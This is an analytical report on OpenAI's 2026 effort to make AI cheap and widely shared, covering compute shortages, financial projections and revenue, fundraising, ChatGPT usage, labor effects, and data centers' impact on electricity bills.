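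OpenAI contributed to this, but it is impossible to say how much. SemiAnalysis named fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer AI companies among the causes, but gave more weight to AI agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Code, and to the popularity of open-weight models and image and video generators. AI companies also dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, and they renew their leases on older chips, which keeps those chips from smaller customers. Long contracts give some protection from rising rents, so the shortage probably hurt startups and researchers more than OpenAI.

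Altman's long-run prediction can still be right despite high rents, because a learning curve describes what chips cost to make, and that cost can fall while a shortage drives up rents. High prices also give chipmakers and memory makers a reason to build more factories. But cheaper chip-hours can't explain why AI's price kept falling in 2026. Faster chips, better software and thinner margins had to make up for more expensive rentals.

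The buildout also raises demand for parts before it adds computing capacity. OpenAI and its partners order chips, memory and power equipment long before a new data center can serve anyone, competing with other buyers for the same parts. OpenAI's largest contract, with Oracle, doesn't start until 2027, so most of that capacity comes too late to relieve the 2026 shortage.

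## How OpenAI restated and financed the plan after April 2026

Between June and October 2026, as chip rental prices rose, OpenAI's leaders restated the case for cheap AI several times, giving data centers a different role each time. In the same months, they had to show investors how OpenAI would pay for those data centers. By early December, the revenue meant to pay for them had reportedly stopped growing.

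### The June plan

On June 8, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan titled *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They concede that many of its benefits reached people unevenly, but argue that life changed as access spread. They want everyone to have AI "to use as much as they need", and one of OpenAI's three goals is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

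The plan says OpenAI began as a research organization and then became a product company. In its third phase, the main question is how to make advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful, and easy enough" for everyone. Affordability is a promise about what users pay, whereas in April Altman had promised only cheaper infrastructure. But the plan sets no price or deadline for making AI affordable. It also doesn't mention data centers or compute, although six weeks earlier Altman had said shared prosperity required a huge amount of construction.

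Redistribution also gets less attention. In April, Altman wrote that governments might need to consider new economic models. In June, he and Pachocki wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates, which does not guarantee anyone a share. They do want governments to coordinate on safety and to be able to slow frontier development when needed. If governments slowed development, OpenAI would still owe money under its computing contracts, though it could use more of the capacity to serve customers.

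The history of rural electrification supports only part of the argument. American power companies left most farms without electricity because lines to scattered houses cost too much. Most farms got power only after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives in the 1930s, decades after cities had it. The example is therefore better evidence for public financing of access than for a large private construction program. AI can reach people more easily, though, because many already have internet connections.

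Altman used the same comparison in a June interview at Stanford, which 李 summarized in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. Altman pointed out that early power companies sold light at night, not electricity, and thought AI had yet to find a use that ordinary people grasped as easily. He also expected the compute shortage to last, in some sense, for as long as AI kept improving, because people would use more of it as it got cheaper.

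A lasting shortage makes cheap AI harder to achieve. Prices can fall during a shortage if engineers get more out of every chip, as they did in 2026, but sellers with more customers than they can serve have little reason to pass on all the savings. When the interviewer asked Altman what he would research as a student, he chose ways to make inference cheaper and more plentiful rather than new models.

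### Friar's version

Customers were already complaining about their bills. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* (Morales, 2026) appeared on June 4. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, discussed costs in an essay that OpenAI published on July 31, the day after it cut the prices of its smaller models.

Friar wrote that OpenAI should add the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand", and that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure". OpenAI can own its infrastructure, work with partners or buy what it needs, whichever makes the most economic sense. Altman had presented vertical integration and huge purchases as consequences of a belief in universal prosperity, but Friar treated them as ordinary business choices that OpenAI should make only when the evidence supports them. The evidence she listed was growth in users and workloads,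 commitments from businesses, revenue, progress in the models, and utilization (how much of the time the chips are busy). OpenAI also uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when a project goes ahead.

This argument is more careful than the one in the principle, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI is following it. If OpenAI keeps adding capacity while its chips sit idle or its revenue stalls, it is not following Friar's rule.

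One of Friar's examples is a better argument for improving software than for construction. OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed context, without changing the model itself. The model's score on the public tasks of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Output tokens per percentage point therefore fell about 17-fold (6 × 38.3 ÷ 13.3). OpenAI chose the example, so it's probably an unusually good one.

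"Credible demand" is hard to establish for the years when most of OpenAI's bills come due. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* summarizes a June interview in which Friar said she starts her 2026 and 2027 revenue forecasts from the number of customers and what they pay. For later years, she looks at how much compute OpenAI has bought and reasons that "this amount of compute should equate somewhat to this amount of revenue".

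This is a reasonable way to forecast while every chip sells out. But OpenAI can't use a revenue forecast that starts from the compute to justify buying that compute. Friar has a partial defense, because data centers take years to plan and nobody has firm orders for 2031. She thought OpenAI's largest capacity shortfall was for 2030 to 2032.

On a July 2026 podcast, Altman said OpenAI's main worry in early 2025 had been whether revenue would keep up with the compute it was buying, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. The company therefore started consumer apps and media products, partly to use the chips if other sales grew slowly. OpenAI was thus ordering capacity first and looking for uses afterwards. By the time of the podcast, Altman thought the worry sounded absurd, because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected. OpenAI had dropped many side projects to focus on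 making the best, most abundant and most cost-effective AI.

### Altman's October interview

In October, Altman returned to construction as the way to make AI cheap, speaking to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). He repeated his 2025 idea of robots that build data centers, and now said OpenAI's own robotics program would work on it. "And so we'll try to make a lot of really cheap compute," he said (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI was also learning to build its own data centers and had made its own chip, which he said performed well on intelligence per watt.

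Collison asked why high prices for memory and chips hadn't yet produced more supply. Altman answered, "I think the invisible hand is failing right now." Memory makers almost went bankrupt after building too many factories, so they are cautious about building more.

This is a better argument for huge advance orders than anything in the April principle. If suppliers hold back because they fear another glut, a customer that promises to buy for years takes over some of their risk, and they may build factories that they otherwise wouldn't. The promise helps only if suppliers believe that the customer can pay, so a memory maker that doubts OpenAI's revenue forecasts still has the same reason to be cautious. Altman expected robots to relieve the shortage only "over a long period of time".

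He also disliked charging by the token. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), an edited translation of the interview, records that OpenAI had planned to drop token billing for its next generation of models and charge a single price per task. Customers strongly objected. They preferred to pay by the token even if a model padded its answers, because they feared prices they couldn't check.

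OpenAI had already begun to let some major customers choose to pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, predicted in July that companies would turn to outcome-based pricing within 12 months, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*.

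The unit OpenAI bills by affects who gets the savings when AI becomes cheaper to run. Suppose OpenAI charges $1 for each support request its AI resolves, and its own cost per request falls from 40 cents to 10 cents. The customer still pays $1, and OpenAI's margin rises from 60 cents to 90 cents. Under token billing, the customer's bill falls automatically when a model needs fewer tokens. Charging per resolved request protects customers from paying for failures, and competition could still push the $1 price down. But savings from cheaper infrastructure would take longer to reach users, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether users had received them.

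Altman also raised a problem that lower prices may not solve. If one company can spend $10,000 on compute and its competitor can spend $100,000, he thought the competitor would obviously win. He expected people to get ten times more useful results from the same compute every year. OpenAI had spent about $10 million on a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and he bet that it could repeat the proof a year later for a hundredth of the cost. Gains like that make AI far more useful to a small company, but a competitor with ten times the budget gets the same gains and can still buy ten times as much AI. The effect on their rivalry depends on how much the extra AI is worth.

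### The July projections

In September, the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. In it, OpenAI projected about $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, and negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the same years.

Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays for its operations and its long-term investments:

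free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending

When free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Free cash flow leaves out money that other companies spend on OpenAI's behalf. If Oracle spends $50 billion building a gigawatt of data centers for OpenAI, OpenAI's free cash flow falls only later, as it pays in installments to use them. The $278 billion is therefore much less than the whole plan will cost.

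Stan notes that the $856 billion is about 43% above the $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February. Part of the increase may be because the later figure covers more, since OpenAI described the earlier one as compute and the later one as computing power *and* infrastructure. The projected cash shortfall fell by $27 billion from a May estimate. Spending can rise while the shortfall shrinks if revenue grows faster or partners cover more of the cost.

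Revenue was to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, a 9.7-fold increase, or about 77% a year. 鲍, in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, puts total revenue for the five years at about $840 billion. The table shows what steady growth would produce.

| Year | Revenue with steady growth of 77% a year |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $36 billion |
| 2027 | $64 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion |
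| 2029 | $198 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion |
| Total | $760 billion |

If revenue grew at a steady 77% a year, OpenAI would fall $80 billion short of its own five-year total of $840 billion. The plan therefore needs revenue to grow faster than that in the early years and more slowly later. Even $840 billion would not quite cover the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff and give Microsoft a share of its revenue.

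### Results up to early December

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that revenue grew nearly 50% from the previous quarter. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, Greg Brockman said business was slow in the first half of the year and picked up after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also credited OpenAI's coding tools and ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks.

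Revenue growth then stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below what the company had expected, so its internal target must have been around $62 billion. At a growth rate of 77% a year, or almost 5% a month, revenue would have risen from $50 billion to about $55 billion over those two months.

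OpenAI's annualized revenue combines what it earns from active subscriptions with a yearly projection based on recent use, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. A few weeks of unusually high or low use can therefore change the figure a lot. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish full accounts.

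OpenAI could still come close to its July projection for 2026. If it earns $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, a quarter of its $50 billion annualized revenue, and earned about $6.7 billion in the second, it needs about $6.8 billion from the first quarter to reach $36 billion. The larger problem is 2027, when OpenAI will earn $14 billion less than even the steady path in the table requires if annualized revenue stays at $50 billion. But revenue has been flat for only two months, following a quarter of very fast growth, and that is too short a period to predict a flat year.

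Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter. If that was the quarter in which it had $10 billion in revenue, its costs were $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Some of those costs may not be cash, since companies also count the shares they give employees as a cost.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last almost three years at the current rate. But if the July projection of $278 billion still holds, OpenAI will burn another $233 billion from 2027 through 2030, about $103 billion more than it has, and will have to raise that money from investors or lenders well before 2030.

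### The November round and the delayed listing

Deutscher reported that investors sent OpenAI $11 billion on November 6, in a round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion and could bring in up to $9 billion more. The valuation was about 25 times annualized revenue and almost 50% higher than in the previous round, which had grown to $122 billion by the time it closed in March. By early December, OpenAI was struggling to complete the new round, although it had lowered both the valuation and the amount it wanted since September.

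OpenAI postponed the share listing it had planned for the autumn, officially because of growing public concern about the risks of AI. According to 鲍, some investors attributed the delay to doubt about how the market would value a company that keeps losing money. Asked in September whether the listing might move to 2027, Altman said, "I would say not 2026." EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the target in the first half of 2027.

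Public investors were willing to buy shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. On December 4 its shares were 45% above their offering price. OpenAI's difficulties were therefore probably due more to the company itself than to a general loss of faith in AI.

A stock market listing would give OpenAI a new source of money and outsiders audited quarterly accounts. It would also bring in shareholders who could sell whenever profits disappointed them. These shareholders could not remove the directors, because the Foundation appoints the board, but if their selling pushed down the share price, OpenAI would find it harder to finance its next data center.

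### Oracle's financing and the capacity in use

Oracle also had to raise money because it has to build the data centers before OpenAI pays to use them. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reported that Oracle raised about $9.9 billion by selling shares in November and another $10 billion by selling bonds. On November 20, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. It also counts on vendor financing, customer-supplied hardware and advance payments from customers.

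The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65% interest. When lenders have doubts, they charge more interest, and that raises the cost of a chip-hour. If a company borrowed the whole $50 billion for a gigawatt, it would pay $4 billion a year in interest at 8%, compared with $2.5 billion at 5%. Engineers would have to save the extra $1.5 billion a year elsewhere.

Oracle said its site in Abilene, Texas, was close to completion and that it expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks. Regulators have approved its next gigawatt-scale site, in Shackelford County, Texas. In November OpenAI also signed a six-year deal for 457 megawatts with TensorWave, a small cloud company, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). The first part should start operating in the first half of 2027, and the rest by early 2028.

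OpenAI's current use is less certain. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in August that it would have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 (许, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*). That would be about half of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI had under contract for Stargate by April, though some of the 5 gigawatts may come from other contracts.

On these estimates of $50 billion in annualized revenue and 5 gigawatts, OpenAI earns roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt, a measure Altman and Collison discussed at length in October. Dylan Patel put the basic cost of computing power at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI's revenue at best barely covers its compute.

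The comparison is rough because it combines November's revenue with a forecast of capacity at the end of December. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including chips used for research and training new models. Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic earned $50 billion per gigawatt, but his figure may count only the computing power that serves customers.

He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies could outbid everyone else because they earn more from their compute. That seems truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Their bidding also helps explain why infrastructure has not become cheaper. Dylan Patel says companies that used to rent out capacity for about $13 million per megawatt now ask for $25 million to $50 million.

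### Who loses if demand falls short

OpenAI's shareholders, who include its employees, the Foundation and investors such as SoftBank, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, would lose money first. But they can lose only what their shares are worth, and as of July OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers. If it couldn't pay, its suppliers would bear much of the remaining loss.

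Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages about $60 billion a year. If OpenAI could pay only $45 billion, and Oracle rented the unused quarter of the capacity to other customers at the original price, Oracle would lose nothing. If rents had fallen by 40%, Oracle would recover $9 billion of the missing $15 billion and lose $6 billion a year. Its shareholders would absorb that loss first, and its bondholders would suffer only if the loss grew much larger. In late 2026, with chips scarce, Oracle could probably have found other tenants quickly. Finding them in a slump would be much harder, because whatever had reduced demand for OpenAI's products would probably have hurt the other tenants too. Oracle's November announcement shows that it can pay for construction, but not that OpenAI will be able to pay the rent.

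Smaller suppliers have less protection. TensorWave's new capacity, its largest project so far, will serve only OpenAI. A slump would hurt AMD in more than one way, because it supplies the chips, its venture arm has invested in TensorWave, and it has promised OpenAI some of its own shares.

Investors seem to have understood this. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. Nvidia's fall is weaker evidence because its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

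### Why the need for revenue may pull against low prices

OpenAI has promised users affordable AI and investors almost ten times as much revenue. Both are possible if people buy enough. For the part of the business that sells tokens:

revenue per gigawatt = price per million tokens × millions of tokens sold per gigawatt

If better software lets each gigawatt produce three times as many tokens, OpenAI can cut its price in half and still bring in 50% more revenue per gigawatt, as long as customers buy all the extra tokens. If its average price fell by half every year, it would have to sell about 3.5 times as many tokens each year to reach its revenue target (1.77 ÷ 0.5). By 2030, it would have to sell about 156 times as many as in 2026.

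If demand grows more slowly than that, OpenAI can increase revenue by keeping prices up, showing more advertising, or moving computing power from free users to businesses that pay well. Higher prices and less computing power for free users would both make it harder to give everyone easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute. Developing new models also uses the same chips, and Dylan Patel thought AI companies were giving a smaller share of their compute to customers and more to developing their next models.

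Friar answers that low prices bring in revenue. When useful AI gets cheaper, people give it more work, and their spending pays for research and infrastructure that lower the cost again. She wrote that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. People who stay for six months are probably those who like it most, so the average new user's activity may not grow as much.

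The results so far are mixed. Revenue jumped in the quarter of the July price cuts, though Brockman credited new products. OpenAI cut prices again in late September and October, and revenue stayed flat. According to Landymore, insiders said this was because customers had not increased their spending.

If prices fall and spending stays flat, customers can still benefit, because they may get much more AI for the same money. Part of what Altman promised in the universal prosperity principle would then come true. But OpenAI would not get the growing revenue it needs to pay for its data centers, and Friar's cycle would stop at the step where adoption supports more investment.

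OpenAI told Fortune that it was still very early in realizing AI's economic potential, that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter on an annualized basis, and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Growth in advertising would help OpenAI pay for free access.

Altman had given a more ambitious answer in July, arguing that OpenAI does not need high margins because a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training its models. That would remove most of the conflict, but OpenAI does not expect revenue on that scale by 2030. A 5% profit on the $350 billion it projects for that year would be $17.5 billion, less than half the cash it expects to burn in 2026.

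## Who has shared in the gains by December 2026

Progress toward universal prosperity has been greatest in access to AI. By December 2026, OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, most of whom paid nothing. Income gains are small so far and hard to trace to AI, and some American households probably pay more for electricity because of data centers. OpenAI's ideas for sharing AI's profits remain proposals.

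### How many people use ChatGPT, and how many pay

OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, including business users. Roughly one in twelve weekly users pays, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). On these figures, one in seven of the world's about 8.3 billion people would be using ChatGPT each week, and just over 1% would be paying for it.

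The number of paying users grew by about 70%, from about 59 million in February to 100 million. The February total combines two figures that OpenAI reported separately, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. Leaving out the business users would make the growth look like a doubling. Weekly users grew by a third over the same months, from 900 million, so the share who pay rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

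The figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study co-written by OpenAI researchers. The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with a work account and a private one counts twice, and so does a logged-out user who deletes their cookies and comes back. OpenAI hasn't said whether it still counts this way.

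An outside estimate suggests that OpenAI's figure is roughly the right size. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had one billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The estimate counts monthly instead of weekly users and leaves out the website, so it can't confirm OpenAI's exact number.

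### Use by country and income

Rich countries use AI much more than poor ones. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft based these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. That method may miss people who only have a phone. They are more common in poor countries, so the true gap could be smaller. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral source, though it has little reason to exaggerate this gap.

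In its June policy agenda, OpenAI cited its user base as evidence of its commitment to free access. It said that as many women as men use its tools, that it has more users under 30 and more users over 30 than any other AI platform, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. It gave no sample or method for any of these claims.

The claim about women is the most informative. *How People Use ChatGPT* guessed users' gender from their first names and found that by mid-2025 slightly more than half of the names it could classify were typically feminine. That agrees with OpenAI's statement, although OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper. The claim about age is less informative because it is almost bound to be true of the largest platform, even if young people use it far more than old people do.

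OpenAI's claim that most of its users earn less than $100,000 a year is weak evidence of broad access, because nearly everyone in the world earns less than that. If 5% of workers earned more and made up 40% of ChatGPT's users, the claim would still be true, but a high earner would be about 13 times as likely to use ChatGPT as another worker (40 ÷ 5 = 8, 60 ÷ 95 = 0.63, and 8 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 13). OpenAI also wrote that its user base mirrors "the broader global workforce", which would require a far larger majority than it claimed. OpenAI could test whether access is universal by publishing the share of people at each income level who use ChatGPT in each country.

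### What free users get

In his universal prosperity principle, Altman promises people AI with "a lot of compute power", and people who pay get more of that compute. The newest example is Dots, an always-on agent that OpenAI began offering to paying users worldwide in December. An agent that works through the day uses far more tokens than someone who asks a few questions, so giving it to a billion free users would be very expensive.

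Free users also see advertising, as do subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used OpenAI's advertising platform, which operated in 89 countries. Advertising can pay for access that many people could never afford, as it has for search engines and television. But companies pay more to reach people with money to spend, so an advertising business earns most from free users in rich countries and least from those for whom free access matters most.

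The Keyword noted that OpenAI's large audience lets it offer merchants direct sales inside ChatGPT, where a user can ask a question, get a recommendation and buy the product in a single conversation. A company that earns money from the purchase has some reason to influence the recommendation, even if it keeps its ads separate from its answers.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that Greg Brockman had told employees to prioritize the present value of future revenue over the number of active users, according to Radar Digital. Present value is what future money is worth today, given that a later dollar is worth less than an immediate one:

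present value = revenue in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + revenue in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + ...

Here r is the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, a subscriber who pays $240 a year for three years is worth about $597. A free user who brings in $3 a year from advertising is worth about $7.50, so it would take 80 of them to match one subscriber. These amounts are invented, and a free user may subscribe later. But a company that counts revenue instead of users has a reason to focus on people who can pay rather than on reaching everyone. If Brockman's instruction affects how OpenAI divides its computing power, it will work against universal access.

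### Jobs and pay

The best evidence of harm to workers concerns young people looking for their first jobs. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do or help with many of its tasks. Their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, did not find the mass unemployment some people expected.

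A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work, because some will have found jobs in other fields. This kind of comparison also can't easily separate the effect of AI from other things that affected the same jobs. Many exposed jobs are in software and office work, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Exposure also measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it.

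The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen. A drop in hiring can take time to show up in total employment. If a company with 1,000 employees cuts its annual hiring from 100 people to 80, hiring falls by 20%, but after a year the company is only 2% smaller than it would have been. The French study also relies on timing to link the decline to AI, but European energy prices and interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

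Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people in general. AI could still explain a smaller part of that decline. Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, and unlikely that it has yet reduced employment overall.

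Gains to the whole economy are also modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the money goes to imports, which don't count toward GDP. For example, a $100 data center that uses $70 of foreign equipment adds only $30.

In an economy of somewhat over $30 trillion, 0.3% is more than $90 billion a year, or about $270 per resident if divided equally. The actual gains aren't divided equally, and Furman's estimate doesn't cover who received them. It also measures the effect of building data centers, whereas Altman expects prosperity to come from people creating value with AI. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". But GDP misses some of what users gain, because free help with a tax form or a school essay has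 no price.

Workers' share of income has fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 could be the first year that share was below half since records began in 1929.

Labor's share of income can fall while pay rises. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 3%, a 50% share drops to about 49%. The share also doesn't show why profits grew. AI may have contributed by enriching chipmakers or by doing work that people used to do, but companies' pricing power, trade and weak unions also affect the share. Still, the decline is consistent with Altman's 2021 warning that AI would move power from labor to capital unless policy changed.

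### Why a data center can lower electricity bills or raise them

People who live near data centers or share a power grid with them may bear costs even if they don't use AI. Most worry about their electricity bills, which a large new customer can raise or lower.

Power companies have high fixed costs, such as lines and substations, that they spread over all the electricity they sell. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy. Its average cost is 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the fixed cost of each falls from 10 cents to 8.3 cents. If the extra demand raises the price of energy to 5 cents, the average cost falls to 13.3 cents and everyone can pay less. If power is scarce and the price of energy rises to 8 cents, the average cost rises to 16.3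 cents.

Until 2024, the first outcome seems to have been more common in the United States. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities.

Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states with many and few data centers could be misleading. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would be. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the old plan affects electricity prices today only through data centers. That is debatable, since highways also attract factories and suburbs, which use power differently. The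 plan also predicts the location of data centers only weakly, although the result held up in a statistical test designed for that problem.

Watten and colleagues concluded that from 2019 to 2024, data center growth of 160% lowered the average customer's rates by 6%. That 160% is a change of 1.6 on an approximately logarithmic scale, which means roughly a fivefold increase when the amounts are large. By their estimate, an ordinary 160% increase would lower rates by less than 4%.

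Other studies found small effects or none:

- Rutgers (2026) compared bills in ZIP codes where a data center had opened with bills in places that had been paying similar amounts. Bills were about $0.90 a month higher near data centers, a difference that could easily be chance. Across whole utility territories, where regulators actually set rates, the estimates ran from a $0.35 increase to a decrease of about $2, and neither was statistically significant, as Rutgers also reported.
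- National Center for Energy Analytics described a University of Southern California study of local wholesale prices. In the year after a location's first data center opened, the part of the price that reflects crowded power lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour. For a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that would be about $2 if the utility passed on all of it.
- A Georgia Tech paper found a small average increase in retail rates in some US counties after the first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

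These results are weak evidence about the largest AI campuses, because most of the data predates them. Utilities also take years to pass new costs on to households. American residential rates rose roughly in line with inflation from 2019 through 2024, but in 2025 they rose by 6%, more than twice as fast as prices in general, as Latitude Media reported. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect they found.

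### PJM, where scarcity has raised bills

That reversal seems to have happened in PJM, the power grid that serves about 67 million people from the mid-Atlantic coast to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run. Every winning plant receives the same price, set by the most expensive plant that PJM needs.

A small amount of new demand can therefore be very costly for everyone else. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity at $100 each, for a total of $10,000. Data centers then add 5 units of demand, and because plants are scarce, the price rises to $150. The data centers pay the full $750 for their 5 units, but the other customers now pay $15,000 for the same 100 units, an increase of $5,000.

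PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, puts the cost from recent auctions at $29.4 billion (Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). Customers haven't paid all of this yet, because each auction covers a later year.

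The effect on household bills is less certain. According to Consumers for Better Grid's *Real Solutions Rising Bills* (2026), a campaign website, higher capacity costs added $16 to $20 to monthly bills from June 2025. If data centers caused a little under half of that increase, they would have added roughly $7 to $9 a month.

Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, and data centers accounted for 9% of that total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The data centers' share was about $5.1 billion and the total increase was about $17.9 billion, so most of the increase would have had other causes even if that entire share were new.

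PJM shares the blame. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that the model's errors will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, so they have some commercial interest in this conclusion. Their estimate is compatible with the monitor's conclusion, since a badly designed auction makes any new demand more expensive.

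Some of the forecast demand from data centers may never appear, because companies often announce more campuses than they build. If PJM buys power for the unbuilt ones, households help pay for it. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast, warning that consumers could face billions in unnecessary costs (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

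PJM has proposed a remedy that would take effect in June 2027 if federal regulators approve it. New customers of 50 megawatts or more could bring their own supply. If they didn't, PJM could cut their power when the grid was under strain, and it would not buy capacity for them. In the example above, this would remove the extra 5 units and return the price to $100.

### OpenAI's promise to pay its own way

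OpenAI promised in January 2026 to pay its "own way on energy" at every Stargate site, so that its operations wouldn't raise local electricity prices. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) gives three examples. In Wisconsin, its partners are paying for all the power infrastructure through a special rate. In Michigan, the project is paying for battery storage to supplement the utility's existing supply. In Texas, SB Energy plans to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the power for a campus in Milam County.

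On November 5, OpenAI published more detailed commitments in what it calls a National Community Compact. It promises to give financial assurances, before major spending begins, that protect a utility's other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. Without them, a utility that spends $500 million on lines for a campus that never opens will usually try to recover the money from its other customers.

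OpenAI also promised a separate agreement for each campus, yearly progress reports, published figures for water and electricity use, and noise studies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It will avoid secrecy agreements with public officials except for narrow purposes such as security. At its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, the utility can cut the power it delivers by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high.

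These commitments apply only to future American campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. Much of its capacity comes from data centers that Oracle and other companies build. The January promise covers the Stargate sites among them, but there OpenAI relies on its partners' arrangements with local utilities.

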